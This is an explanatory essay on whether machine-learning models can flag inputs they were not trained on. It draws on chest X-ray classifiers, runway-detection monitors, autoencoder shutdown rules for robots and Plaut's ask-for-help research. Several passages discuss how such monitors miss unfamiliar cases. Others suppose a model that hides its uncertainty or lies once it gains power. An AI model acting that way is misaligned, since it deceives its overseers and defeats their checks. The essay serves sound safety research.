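# Can capable models detect inputs they were not trained to handle?

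## What counts as an illegal input, and what it means to flag one

An input to a computer program is legal if it is of a kind that its developers specified the program to handle, or that someone can show it handles correctly. Every other input is illegal. The line is easy to draw for most software but much harder in machine learning, where a training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the function's rules by adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The model will then return an answer for almost any input of the right size and format, including inputs that nobody meant to give it. Researchers in medicine, aviation and computer science look for ways to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the answer. Whether a sufficiently capable model could flag them itself is disputed.

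### Preconditions, written and unwritten

A function in ordinary software has a precondition, a statement that must be true of the input before the function runs. The factorial function multiplies the whole numbers from 1 up to n, so n has to be a whole number, zero or greater. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a logic in which, if the precondition holds when a correct piece of code starts, a stated result holds when it finishes. If the precondition fails, there is no guarantee about the result, and the program may crash, loop forever or return garbage. Programmers often start a function with a line that tests the input and stops the program if the test fails. A parser, the part of a program that reads text in a fixed format, also checks its input. Every string of characters either fits the format's grammar or doesn't, and the parser rejects the ones that don't.

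A program can have a precondition without checking it. Binary search, which finds a name in a list by repeatedly halving the list, works only if the list is sorted, but programmers seldom check this first because the check takes longer than the search. An unsorted list is still clearly an illegal input, because the documentation says the list must be sorted.

*CheXNet* (2017) introduced a learned function, a neural network of 121 layers that takes a chest X-ray image and outputs the probability of a pathology. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, built a version with fifteen outputs, fourteen for findings such as pneumonia and one for "no finding". Their code shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels, cuts smaller squares out of it and passes these to the network, whose last step turns every output into a number between 0 and 1. The code therefore has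 a precondition, in effect, that the input must be a grid of pixels of a certain size. A photograph of a cat meets this precondition after resizing, and the network returns fifteen probabilities for it.

Nobody wrote the stronger precondition that would exclude the cat because engineers mostly turn to learned models when they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and they use examples in place of a specification, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Some researchers try to recover the missing specification afterwards. In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) start from a trained network and infer conditions on its data.

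Statisticians treat the process that produced a model's training examples as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. An input drawn from some other process is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The standard theory assumes that future inputs are drawn independently from the training distribution. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that nobody knows the exact form of this distribution, and that once it shifts, we can't conclude anything about the model's accuracy without further assumptions.

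### Four tests of illegality

Without an agreed precondition, people mean at least four things when they call an input illegal. To see the differences, suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray classifier to move images with likely disease to the top of the radiologist's queue. Three images arrive. The first is a photograph of a cat. The second is an ordinary chest X-ray from a new scanner, and the training set had no images from that make. The third is a sharp, correctly taken X-ray of a patient whose disease was absent from the training set.

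Photographs like the one of the cat do not normally pass through a radiology department's systems. A more realistic example is a knee X-ray filed under the wrong label. Wollek and colleagues gave their classifier thousands of X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts, and they report that it labelled every one as showing lung disease.

**Breach of a written specification.** Some X-ray products have a written specification. The FDA, which clears medical devices in the United States, publishes the indications for use of SmartChest, a triage program. They cover frontal chest X-rays of adults, and of 18-to-21-year-olds whom doctors treat like adults. The FDA form for a similar product, qXR-PTX-PE, contains the phrase "adult chest X-ray images". If the hospital's classifier had a specification like these, the cat image would breach it. The image from the new scanner and the X-ray of the unfamiliar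 disease would comply, because both are frontal views of adults. A breach is not necessarily dangerous. Dario and colleagues, who study cameras that help aircraft land, note that performance may decline outside the written conditions (which engineers call the operational design domain) without creating a safety problem.

If an illegal input is one from outside the training distribution, all three images are illegal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count images from different machines and hospitals among the ordinary shifts that deployed models encounter. A new scanner causes a covariate shift, in which the image looks different but the correct label stays the same. A new disease causes a semantic shift, in which the correct label is not one the model has.

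The boundary of the training distribution is hard to place. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It isn't clear at which step the pictures left the distribution. Guérin and colleagues say that only the training images are unambiguously inside it. The training data also may not match the specification. When Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training images of runways with the written landing conditions, about 64% complied.

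An input can be counted as illegal if the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer for x. Everything else is "out of model scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, so a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. Under this definition, the X-ray from the new scanner may be legal if the model still reads it correctly, but the unfamiliar disease probably isn't. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) withheld six diseases from training and found that models tended to report "no disease" when one of the six appeared alone. The average loss of accuracy was small, and models still recognised disease when a withheld condition occurred together with a familiar one.

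A photograph of a cat is a hard case for the claim by Guérin and colleagues that a model cannot be right about an object outside its list of classes. A classifier with fourteen separate disease outputs could put all of them near zero, and "none of these diseases" is literally true of the cat. Wollek and colleagues added their "no finding" output to distinguish a healthy chest from a picture that doesn't show a chest. The test depends on the model, so a different network has a different set of illegal inputs. Nobody can apply it directly at the moment of use, because that would require the true answer.

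A test based on harm depends on what people do with the output, and so on the procedure around the model as much as on the image. A radiologist who opens the cat photograph will delete it, so the output is wrong but does no harm. In an automatic queue, a confident false alarm moves up, and Wollek and colleagues point out that a patient with a collapsed lung then waits longer. An unfamiliar disease is more serious, because the classifier labels the chest healthy and the image moves down the queue. Shi and colleagues warn that this delay can be life-threatening.

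| Image | Breaks the specification? | Outside the training distribution? | Answer wrong? | Harm if someone acts on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model reports disease | Only if it delays a patient |
| X-ray from a new scanner | No | Yes | Perhaps not | None if the answer is right |
| X-ray of an unfamiliar disease | No | Yes | Probably | Possibly grave |

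The most dangerous of the three images meets the written specification. A strict out-of-distribution detector would reject every image from the new scanner, no matter how accurately the classifier labels them.

### Detectors, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A detector is any function that maps an input to "accept" or "flag". Most detectors compute a score, such as the highest probability the classifier gives to any label, and compare it with a threshold. If the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold, raising the threshold makes it flag more illegal inputs but also more legal ones.

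Dario and colleagues give figures from which one can work out both effects. Their network had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images from landing aircraft, and it failed on about a fifth of them. They then ran three detectors in a row and took a flag from any one as a rejection. Scaled to 1,000 images, the results were these:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 97 | 105 | 202 |
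| Network right | 311 | 487 | 798 |

The system flagged 97 of the 202 inputs it should have flagged, a recall of 48%. It also flagged 311 of the 798 inputs it should have accepted, a false-positive rate of 39%. Using only the detector that reads the network's internal values lowers the false-positive rate to 8%, but it also lowers recall to 20%. Dario and colleagues judge that systems with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

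Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

When illegal inputs are rare, a detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms. If a hospital had 10,000 images a month, 20 of them misfiled images of knees and hands, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 proper chest X-rays.

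A recall figure also means little unless the reader knows which definition of an illegal input it uses. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the correct labels, so its recall for OOD inputs was 100% by construction. They then measured what share of the classifier's errors it caught. Median recall of these errors was below 93% when the OOD images showed objects outside the classifier's list of classes, and lower still when they were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered versions of familiar images. The errors it missed were on ordinary, in-distribution images.

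### Where to put the check

A hand-written rule can check facts about an image before it reaches the model, such as the body part in the file's label, the view, and the patient's age. The rule's main appeal is that engineers can verify and certify it, but it depends entirely on the facts it checks. Hospital staff attach labels by hand, and a knee image labeled as a chest passes the check. Dario and colleagues found the same limit when they added fog and blur to their runway images. Their rule checked the aircraft's position and attitude, which had not changed, so it could not have caught any of the corrupted images.

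A separate learned monitor checks the data instead. One of the monitors in the runway experiment measures four properties of each image, including brightness, and flags values that were rare in training. Others use the classifier's internal values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues for this approach because an image can seem valid and produce a confident output while the internal features that should support the answer are missing. The approach does well on misfiled body parts. Wollek and colleagues measured how far the classifier's internal values for an image lay from those typical of each known class, and got an average AUC of 0.98.

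In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried a wide range of detectors on chest diseases absent from the classifier's training, and none did reliably better than chance. Shi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.87 on a similar task, probably because they fitted their monitors to labelled examples of the same six diseases they tested on. Cao and colleagues tuned on one disease and tested on others, which is closer to the problem of detecting a disease that nobody has labelled.

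The check can also take the form of self-monitoring, in which the same weights produce both the answer and the flag. The simplest version treats low confidence as a warning, but it works poorly. In the X-ray study, flagging images whose strongest output was low gave an average AUC of 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that low confidence reflects uncertainty about which label to choose, which is different from whether the image belongs to the training distribution. Wollek and colleagues got better results by adding 3,088 non-chest images, half everyday photographs and half X-rays of other body parts, and training the network to put every output near zero for them. The AUC rose to 0.999, with no clear loss in diagnosing chests. It was 0.91 when they added only photographs. They did not test the method on unfamiliar diseases.

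### The dispute

People disagree about how far anyone can rely on a check inside the model. One position is that a sufficiently capable model has learned enough about the world to recognise a cat, a strange scanner or its own unreliable answer, and can flag each of them even if nobody listed it in advance. The opposing argument is that the model also learns flagging from partial data, which may not include what will arrive next year, and that testing gives a measured error rate but no proven upper limit on errors. A third position is that engineers should write down which inputs are legal, as programmers do for the factorial function, and test inputs against that definition. The X-ray of the unfamiliar disease is a problem for all three positions, because it meets the written specification and looks much like the model's training images.

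## The case that a capable model can flag illegal inputs itself

A radiologist who has never come across a certain disease can still notice a shadow that fits nothing she knows, and show the image to a colleague. Some researchers and forum writers expect a capable enough model to manage something similar. They seldom write the argument out in full, but pieced together from their work it goes roughly like this:

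1. A model can't do a task well unless it has learned what normal cases look like.
2. When an input departs from the normal, the departure shows up in something the model computes: a large prediction error ("surprise"), low confidence in the answer, or an explicit judgement that something is off.
3. More capable models have more accurate models of what is normal.
4. So developers can train a sufficiently capable model to flag departures, or simply tell it to.

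"Normal" here means typical of the training distribution, so an illegal input is one from outside it. The argument applies to wrong or harmful answers only when unfamiliar inputs cause them.

Premise 1 is close to true by construction for language models, which continue a text one word or word fragment at a time. Training adjusts the weights to give high probability to the words that actually come next, so the model has to estimate which words normally follow a given text. A word's surprise is then exactly −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A word with p = 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and a word with p = 1/1000 carries about 10. The premise is less certain for classifiers. A network could learn to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs without learning what a chest looks like, which would explain why Wollek and colleagues' classifier reported lung disease in every knee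 image.

Premise 3 is a claim about scale, and experiments can test it. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which has to hold even for departures nobody anticipated, because otherwise developers would again have to list them in advance. The signal also has to be distinguishable from ordinary difficulty, since a blurry but normal X-ray lowers a model's confidence too. And a better understanding of normal inputs doesn't help a model detect an illegal input that leaves no trace in anything it computes.

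### Compress the input, and stop if it won't compress

Engineers can build premise 2 into a machine with an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The first half squeezes the input into a short list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt versions of the training examples match the originals closely. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network keeps whatever is most useful for rebuilding the kind of input it was trained on. The mismatch that remains is the residual, usually the mean squared error

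r(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where x has n numbers and x̂ is the rebuilt version.

Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors that always agreed in the training data, and the autoencoder can store only one number per reading. It can store the average. A reading of (60, 60) is stored as 60 and reconstructed as (60, 60), with a residual of 0. A reading of (60, 90) is stored as 75 and reconstructed as (75, 75). Each number is off by 15, so the residual is 225. The higher residual flags the disagreement between the sensors, even though nobody trained the network to detect it.

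A commenter in the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* proposed using this as a general safety rule. The thread had opened with a question about whether an agent could lose its intended goal in an unfamiliar setting and keep its skills, like a soldier who defects and still fights well. The proposed rule works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the data that the agent trained on.
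2. While the agent is running, pass each new input through the autoencoder and compute the residual.
3. If the residual is below a threshold, let the agent act.
4. If it is above the threshold, ignore the agent's output and hand control to a simpler program that shuts the machine down safely.

In the commenter's example, an AI agent controls an Atlas humanoid robot in a factory. The robot drops a part and tries to retrieve it, a task it has practised in simulation, but opens the emergency exit in the process. The camera then shows bright daylight, open sky and buildings, which the autoencoder can't compress into a description of a factory without a huge residual. The lower-level controller takes over and stops the robot.

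Because the agent has no say in the shutdown, its goals and intelligence don't affect the rule, but the choice of threshold does. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes two ways to set the threshold. Engineers can base it on the largest residual of any training example, which lets a single outlier determine it, or on a multiple of the standard deviation of the average error, which Manevitz and colleagues found to work better.

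A later comment adds a second check, on the agent's own predictions. The agent predicts what its sensors will show over the next few moments, giving probabilities where several things could happen. A separate process compares these predictions with the actual readings and adds up the error. If the total reaches some multiple of its usual level in simulation, the machine shuts down. The commenter wasn't sure how to add up the error robustly. After a shutdown, developers could add the surprising cases to the training data, though the commenter would want a human to approve each update. Otherwise a robot could shut down outside the factory, train on data from outdoors, restart and wander further.

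Another participant replied that an autoencoder might also compress some unfamiliar inputs well. The proposed autoencoder is also a separate network that monitors the agent, so it is unclear whether this counts as the model flagging inputs itself.

In the early 1990s, Pomerleau had built a version without that separation for a self-driving test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. His network passed a road image of 30 by 32 pixels through a small layer of internal units to produce a steering direction. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes how he gave the network a second set of outputs, one for each pixel, and trained it to rebuild the image from the same internal units it used for steering. Training took about three minutes of human driving. He then tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch that changed from a single-lane path to a two-lane street, and compared its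 steering with a person's. Steering error tended to rise with reconstruction error, with a correlation of 0.92.

This is about the strongest support for premise 2. The signal tracked the network's mistakes as well as how unfamiliar the road was, and it came from the same weights that did the steering, so it counts as self-monitoring. The team also used the signal to slow the vehicle when reconstruction got worse and to switch between networks trained on different kinds of road. The vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

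But Pomerleau's explanation of why the method works raises a problem for premise 3. He says the network can't encode arbitrary images because it has few internal units and was trained on a narrow range of situations. A larger network trained on many kinds of scene might reconstruct an image of a fork in the road almost perfectly and still be unable to determine which way to steer. More capability could then weaken the reconstruction signal, so anyone who expects capable models to be better at flagging must rely on some other signal improving with scale.

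Later robots kept the fallback but returned to using a separate detector. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to decide when a camera-guided robot should stop relying on its neural network and return to a cautious, pre-set behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, the robot travelled 50% faster than with the cautious behaviour alone. In new ones, it slowed down and collected more training data. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) moves the check into the planning stage, where the residual helps determine the robot's actions.

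### Recognising an odd case without knowing what to do

Stopping a robot takes less knowledge than steering it through a place it has never seen. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a research agenda around this difference. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), he argues that many safety failures happen because conditions in use differ from those in training, and that no amount of preparation will prevent this. He proposes that developers instead train systems to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar or they are uncertain, and then to ask for help or fall back on something safe.

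He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Training on every possible situation is impractical, and the world changes, so a system may encounter something that didn't exist when its training ended. Constant human supervision gets harder as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly to stop a bad action. A second AI system could supervise the first, but it could fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way.

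Plaut argues that a capable system won't necessarily do the right thing in new situations, and gives the example of a robot that makes coffee. The counter held only mugs and ingredients during training, but now there is also a vase on it. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so a cleverer robot with the same data would be no better able to tell which is true.

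The robot could still recognise that something is different, because its training data show whether a vase has ever stood on the counter before. They don't show whether people would let it break the vase. This difference is the best reason to think that flagging an odd case is easier than handling it. In Plaut's framework, the agent only has to detect that its present situation is unlike its earlier ones.

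It is hard to define when an input is "unlike" the training data. Every kitchen counter differs in some detail from every earlier one, and a robot that asked about each new coffee stain would be useless. In Plaut's medical example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar cancer risk, so a system can treat them alike. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, they would be very different cases despite looking almost the same. Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors measure the kind of similarity that matters.

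Human experts can often tell when a case is beyond them. A family doctor who can't name a rash can often tell that it isn't one of the usual ones, and refers the patient to a dermatologist. She too learned from a limited set of cases, so a model's limited training doesn't by itself rule out the same ability. The analogy is weaker evidence about whether current training methods would teach it. A doctor learns when to refer partly by hearing what happened to the patients she referred and the ones she didn't. Some of the skill may also be missing from written records. In a discussion of *Value generalisation 2*, a forum post on how AI systems extend human values to new cases, one participant remarks that people don't recognise an out-of-distribution situation by thinking it through in words. If so, a language model could read many case notes and learn little about the moment when a doctor first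 felt that something was wrong.

### What Plaut's theorems and experiments support

Plaut and his colleagues have proved that asking for help can work, given a good detector. They start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out only when it's too late. So the researchers add a mentor, who shows the agent what to do whenever it asks.

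The agent's regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's own. The theorem describes an algorithm for which both the regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink towards zero. If the number of requests grew like √T, for instance, the agent would ask about 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%).

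The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. The algorithm also has to compute the similarity between states perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A second theorem, which Plaut proved with Sarah Liaw, needs no mentor. The agent can abstain at each step for a reward of zero, and it moves into less familiar states only gradually. This theorem also assumes that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a state is, and that the reward for acting does not drop suddenly from one state to the next. Both results show what an agent could do if premise 2 were true, but neither is evidence that it is true.

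The experiments are less encouraging, at least for small models. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall, still dodging enemies. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared rules for when to do so. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level.

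The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which made help more likely on levels that took longer. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. He suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the changes detectors usually have to pick up. A defender of premise 2 could answer that this agent had no knowledge of coins, and that a model with some general knowledge of games would easily detect the change.

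Plaut's work with language models comes closer to testing that answer. His group gave twelve models 144 tasks that involved using simulated software tools, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. When the researchers told the models that they must quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Safety rose by 0.64 on average for the proprietary models, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

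This supports the part of the conclusion that says developers can simply tell a capable model to flag illegal inputs, since the models were not retrained. However, "illegal" in this experiment meant potentially harmful, not unfamiliar, and average scores don't show how many dangerous tasks a model missed or how many safe ones it abandoned. Plaut adds that the instruction may have worked as a general reminder about safety, and that the option to quit may have had no special effect. His group also found that the probability a language model assigns to its chosen answer in a multiple-choice test helps predict whether the answer is right, especially in more capable models.

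There is also some evidence from everyday use. According to Anthropic's summary of a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, reposted by CFA UK, the agent stops to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This shows that a deployed model does raise questions unprompted, but the comparison doesn't measure how often it stops at the right moment.

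All of this assumes that the model reports its doubts honestly. Plaut accepts that a model with bad goals would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He wants his approach to be part of training, rather than a way to catch such a model after release. The agent would be designed to be uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

### Why not put the check outside?

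A hospital or a software company might prefer a separate filter that is small, cheap and easy to inspect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking innocent ones.

One reason to put judgement in the model is that a separate filter usually has to be weaker than the model to be worth having. If the filter needs as much computing power as the model, it loses most of its cost advantage, and someone then has to make sure that the filter is trustworthy. A check inside the model doesn't have to be weaker, because anything the model works out in order to follow a prompt can also be used to decide whether to follow it. Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be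 separated from judgement.

The theorem supports the argument less than that conclusion suggests. It shows that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. It also concerns deliberately disguised prompts, whereas images from a new X-ray scanner may be unfamiliar to a model but nobody has disguised them. A model with enough computing power to recognise a harmful prompt may still not refuse it.

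In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic nonetheless generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because judgement can adapt to situations that the rules failed to anticipate. Anthropic accepts that this makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks clear rules make more sense where errors would be very serious or where there is reason to doubt that judgement is robust enough. By that standard, a hospital deciding which X-rays a radiologist sees first would have good reason to use a rule.

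## The case that a learned detector shares the gaps in its training data

A model can flag illegal inputs by itself only if a departure from the normal shows up in something the model computes, even when nobody anticipated that departure. The opposing argument starts from the fact that training data are always partial. Many functions fit any finite set of examples, and they can give different outputs for other inputs, including different decisions about whether to flag them. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, whether the model flags it therefore depends on which of these functions training produced, and the examples can't determine that.

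People seldom write this argument out in full either. Its parts come mostly from work on other questions, such as whether a machine can learn what people value.

### Counting the rules that fit

A 2-by-2 image whose pixels are each black or white can take 2⁴ = 16 forms. A detector either accepts or flags each form, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible detectors. If someone labels 10 of the 16 images, 2⁶ = 64 detectors match those labels, one for every way of labelling the other six. For each unlabelled image, 32 of these detectors flag it and 32 accept it. An eleventh label reduces the 64 detectors to 32, which still split evenly on each of the remaining five images. Singling out one detector takes all 16 labels, which leaves no new images to detect.

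In *Magical Categories*, an essay on teaching human values to machines, Eliezer Yudkowsky counts the possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. They can be sorted into two groups in 2^(2^65,536) ways. Identifying one of these ways from labels alone would take at least 2^65,536 labelled examples. Wollek and colleagues' X-ray classifier shrinks its images to the same size, but X-rays have many shades of grey, so it has far more possible inputs.

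Networks can still learn useful rules from a few thousand images because every learning method favours some of the rules that fit the data over others. This tendency is called inductive bias. In a neural network, it comes from how the units connect, the starting weights and the procedure that adjusts the weights. A learner without any inductive bias would do no better than a coin toss on every new image, including one of an ordinary healthy chest. Developers therefore can't fix the problem by removing the bias, even though it may favour a different rule from the one they had in mind.

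Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he has never managed to trace to a source and that may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army had 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it classified the other 100 photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

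Both rules, "tank" and "cloudy", fit all 200 photos. The researchers rightly tested on photos they had held back, but those photos had the same gap as the training set. A detector could easily fail in the same way. If a hospital's misfiled knee images all came from one portable machine, a detector trained on them might learn to flag any image from that machine, and testing it on more images from the same hospital would not expose the mistake.

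### New, but in which respect?

Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and developers to build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would not miss a distinction that is trivial for people.

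Yudkowsky answers with a toy example in which a machine is trained on three smiles and assorted frowns, cats, boats and cars, then later encounters molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts these as smiles and a rule that doesn't both fit the training set. The rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, but the correct one is whichever matches what people want.

Plaut distinguishes recognising an odd case from knowing what to do about it, which suggests that a machine could flag Yudkowsky's molecular smiley face as new and leave people to decide whether it is a smile. Yudkowsky's example is about choosing the label, so by itself it doesn't show that novelty detection fails.

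But novelty is ambiguous in the same way. Yudkowsky notes that telling two photos apart is trivial, because a program can compare them pixel by pixel. A detector that flagged every image not identical to a training image would never miss a new one and wouldn't need any inductive bias, but it would also flag every new patient. A useful detector has to accept new images that resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, and the images alone don't determine which respects those are. A new scanner may change every pixel slightly, while an unfamiliar disease changes only a few hundred. The scanner's image may then be more unusual by a pixel measure, even though a doctor would find the diseased chest more unusual. Someone has to choose the measure of novelty, or the training procedure's inductive bias will determine it by default.

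An autoencoder's residual on new inputs also depends on which function it learned, of those that fit the training data, even though nobody trains it to flag anything. In the earlier example of the two temperature sensors, the autoencoder flagged a reading of (60, 90) because the one number it stored was the average. If temperatures are whole numbers below 1,000, it could instead pack both readings into that number, storing (60, 60) as 60,060 and (60, 90) as 60,090. Like the first autoencoder, this one rebuilds every training example perfectly, but it also rebuilds the faulty reading with a residual of 0.

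A small network would be much more likely to learn the average than the packing trick because it tends to learn simple functions, so the method will probably work here. But the training readings would have been the same whichever one it learned.

### A detector for the detector

Suppose the hospital discovers that its classifier misreads certain images and trains a detector to catch them. The detector learns only from the mistakes that staff have found so far. If it misses some bad images, the hospital can train another detector on those, but that one also learns only from the misses staff have found. Each new detector may help, but none can learn from kinds of images that nobody has collected yet, so there is always a reason to add another.

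How much an extra detector helps depends on whether it misses the same inputs as the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of illegal inputs and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same inputs, 10% get past both and the second detector adds nothing. There is little reason to assume that detectors that learn from the same images miss inputs independently. The assumption is more reasonable for a detector built on different data or a different principle, but even the three different detectors in the runway experiment together accepted about half of the images on which the network failed.

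If the model itself checks for inputs it wasn't trained to handle, the check can still fail on those inputs, because it comes from the same weights and training data as the answer. When Plaut's group told language models to quit unless they could rule out harm, the models' responses still depended on how training had shaped their handling of such instructions.

Large language models have fewer everyday gaps. They have read about cats, knees and X-ray scanners, and would probably not mistake one for another. The argument still applies to anything that is missing from that text, or is present only in a form that doesn't bear on the new case. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. He says a machine would not learn whether switching it off was murder from pictures of living and dead people in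 ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no effect on how anyone would have labelled the pictures. A detector trained on those pictures might flag the strange equipment around her bed, but it would have no particular reason to flag the moral question.

The regress stops at a check that nobody trained, such as a hand-written rule about the file's label. A hand-written rule has gaps too, but hospital staff can find them by reading the rule.

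### The new machine on the factory floor

In the same forum thread, a participant objected to the proposal to shut down a factory robot whenever an autoencoder can't compress its camera image. People want such a safeguard, the participant argued, because an agent's skills might carry over to unfamiliar situations while its goal doesn't. But the autoencoder's skill at compression might carry over too, and then it could compress an unfamiliar image and the robot wouldn't shut down. Defining "unfamiliar" as "hard to compress" assumes that this never happens, and so leaves out part of the problem.

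The participant then changes the example from an emergency exit opening onto bright daylight to a new machine on the factory floor that has AI features of its own. The robot's training never included another AI system, so the situation is out-of-distribution, and the robot might pursue the wrong goal around the machine. But the new machine may look and move much like the equipment already there. If so, the autoencoder compresses the scene without trouble, the residual stays below the threshold, and the robot carries on.

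A defender of the proposal might answer that the compressed description is so short that the training data must cover every possible one. With only 10 bits, there would be 1,024 possible descriptions, and a million training images could include hundreds of examples of each. The robot would then have practised in every situation the autoencoder can describe.

The participant anticipates this and replies that covering the descriptions isn't enough, because the descriptions also have to group situations the way people would. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it even though a person sees no difference, so networks evidently don't group images quite as people do. An unfamiliar scene might therefore compress well but to the wrong description, one that belongs to another scene in which the robot's usual behaviour was fine.

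The formula for the residual shows how this could go unnoticed. Suppose the camera image has 256 by 256 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a worker in the distance occupies 8 by 8 of them. The autoencoder encodes the worker as a post and reconstructs those 64 pixels with an error of 0.5 each. The residual is 64 × 0.25 / 65,536, or about 0.0002. If daylight from an open door changed half the image by the same amount per pixel, the residual would be 0.125, 512 times as large. A threshold that catches the open door could easily miss the worker, because the residual is averaged over all pixels and the worker occupies very few.

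The original proposer responded by adding the check on the robot's predictions. This would help if the new machine moved in ways the robot failed to predict, but not if the machine moved predictably and the robot treated it as the wrong kind of thing. For example, the CoinRun agent could have predicted its own run past the coin quite accurately.

The participant who raised the new machine also doubts that "off-distribution" is quite the right concept. The robot needs to stop when its training no longer supports what it is about to do, which depends on its behaviour as well as the picture.

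### Two rules that agree until a date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan takes the argument much further in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. He argues that nobody can ever establish that a language model is safe, and says he has proved this in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*.

Arvan argues that users can type anything they can think of, so the number of functions a model could have learned is practically infinite, while researchers can test only a tiny share of the situations it might face. Some of the most important situations can't be tested directly. For instance, no language model has held power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate that situation and hope the results carry over.

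Arvan then compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie." All the evidence from before that date fits both rules, so he concludes that no research could have shown which one a model had learned. He thinks studying a model's internal workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a small subset of situations. The same construction works for detectors, since "flag every illegal input" and "flag every illegal input until next January, then accept everything" give the same results on every test anyone has run.

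Arvan calls the number of possible prompts uncountable. This is mathematically incorrect, because texts of finite length are countable, and a limit on length makes their number finite. But his argument doesn't depend on the number being infinite, since Yudkowsky's count is finite and still far beyond what anyone could test.

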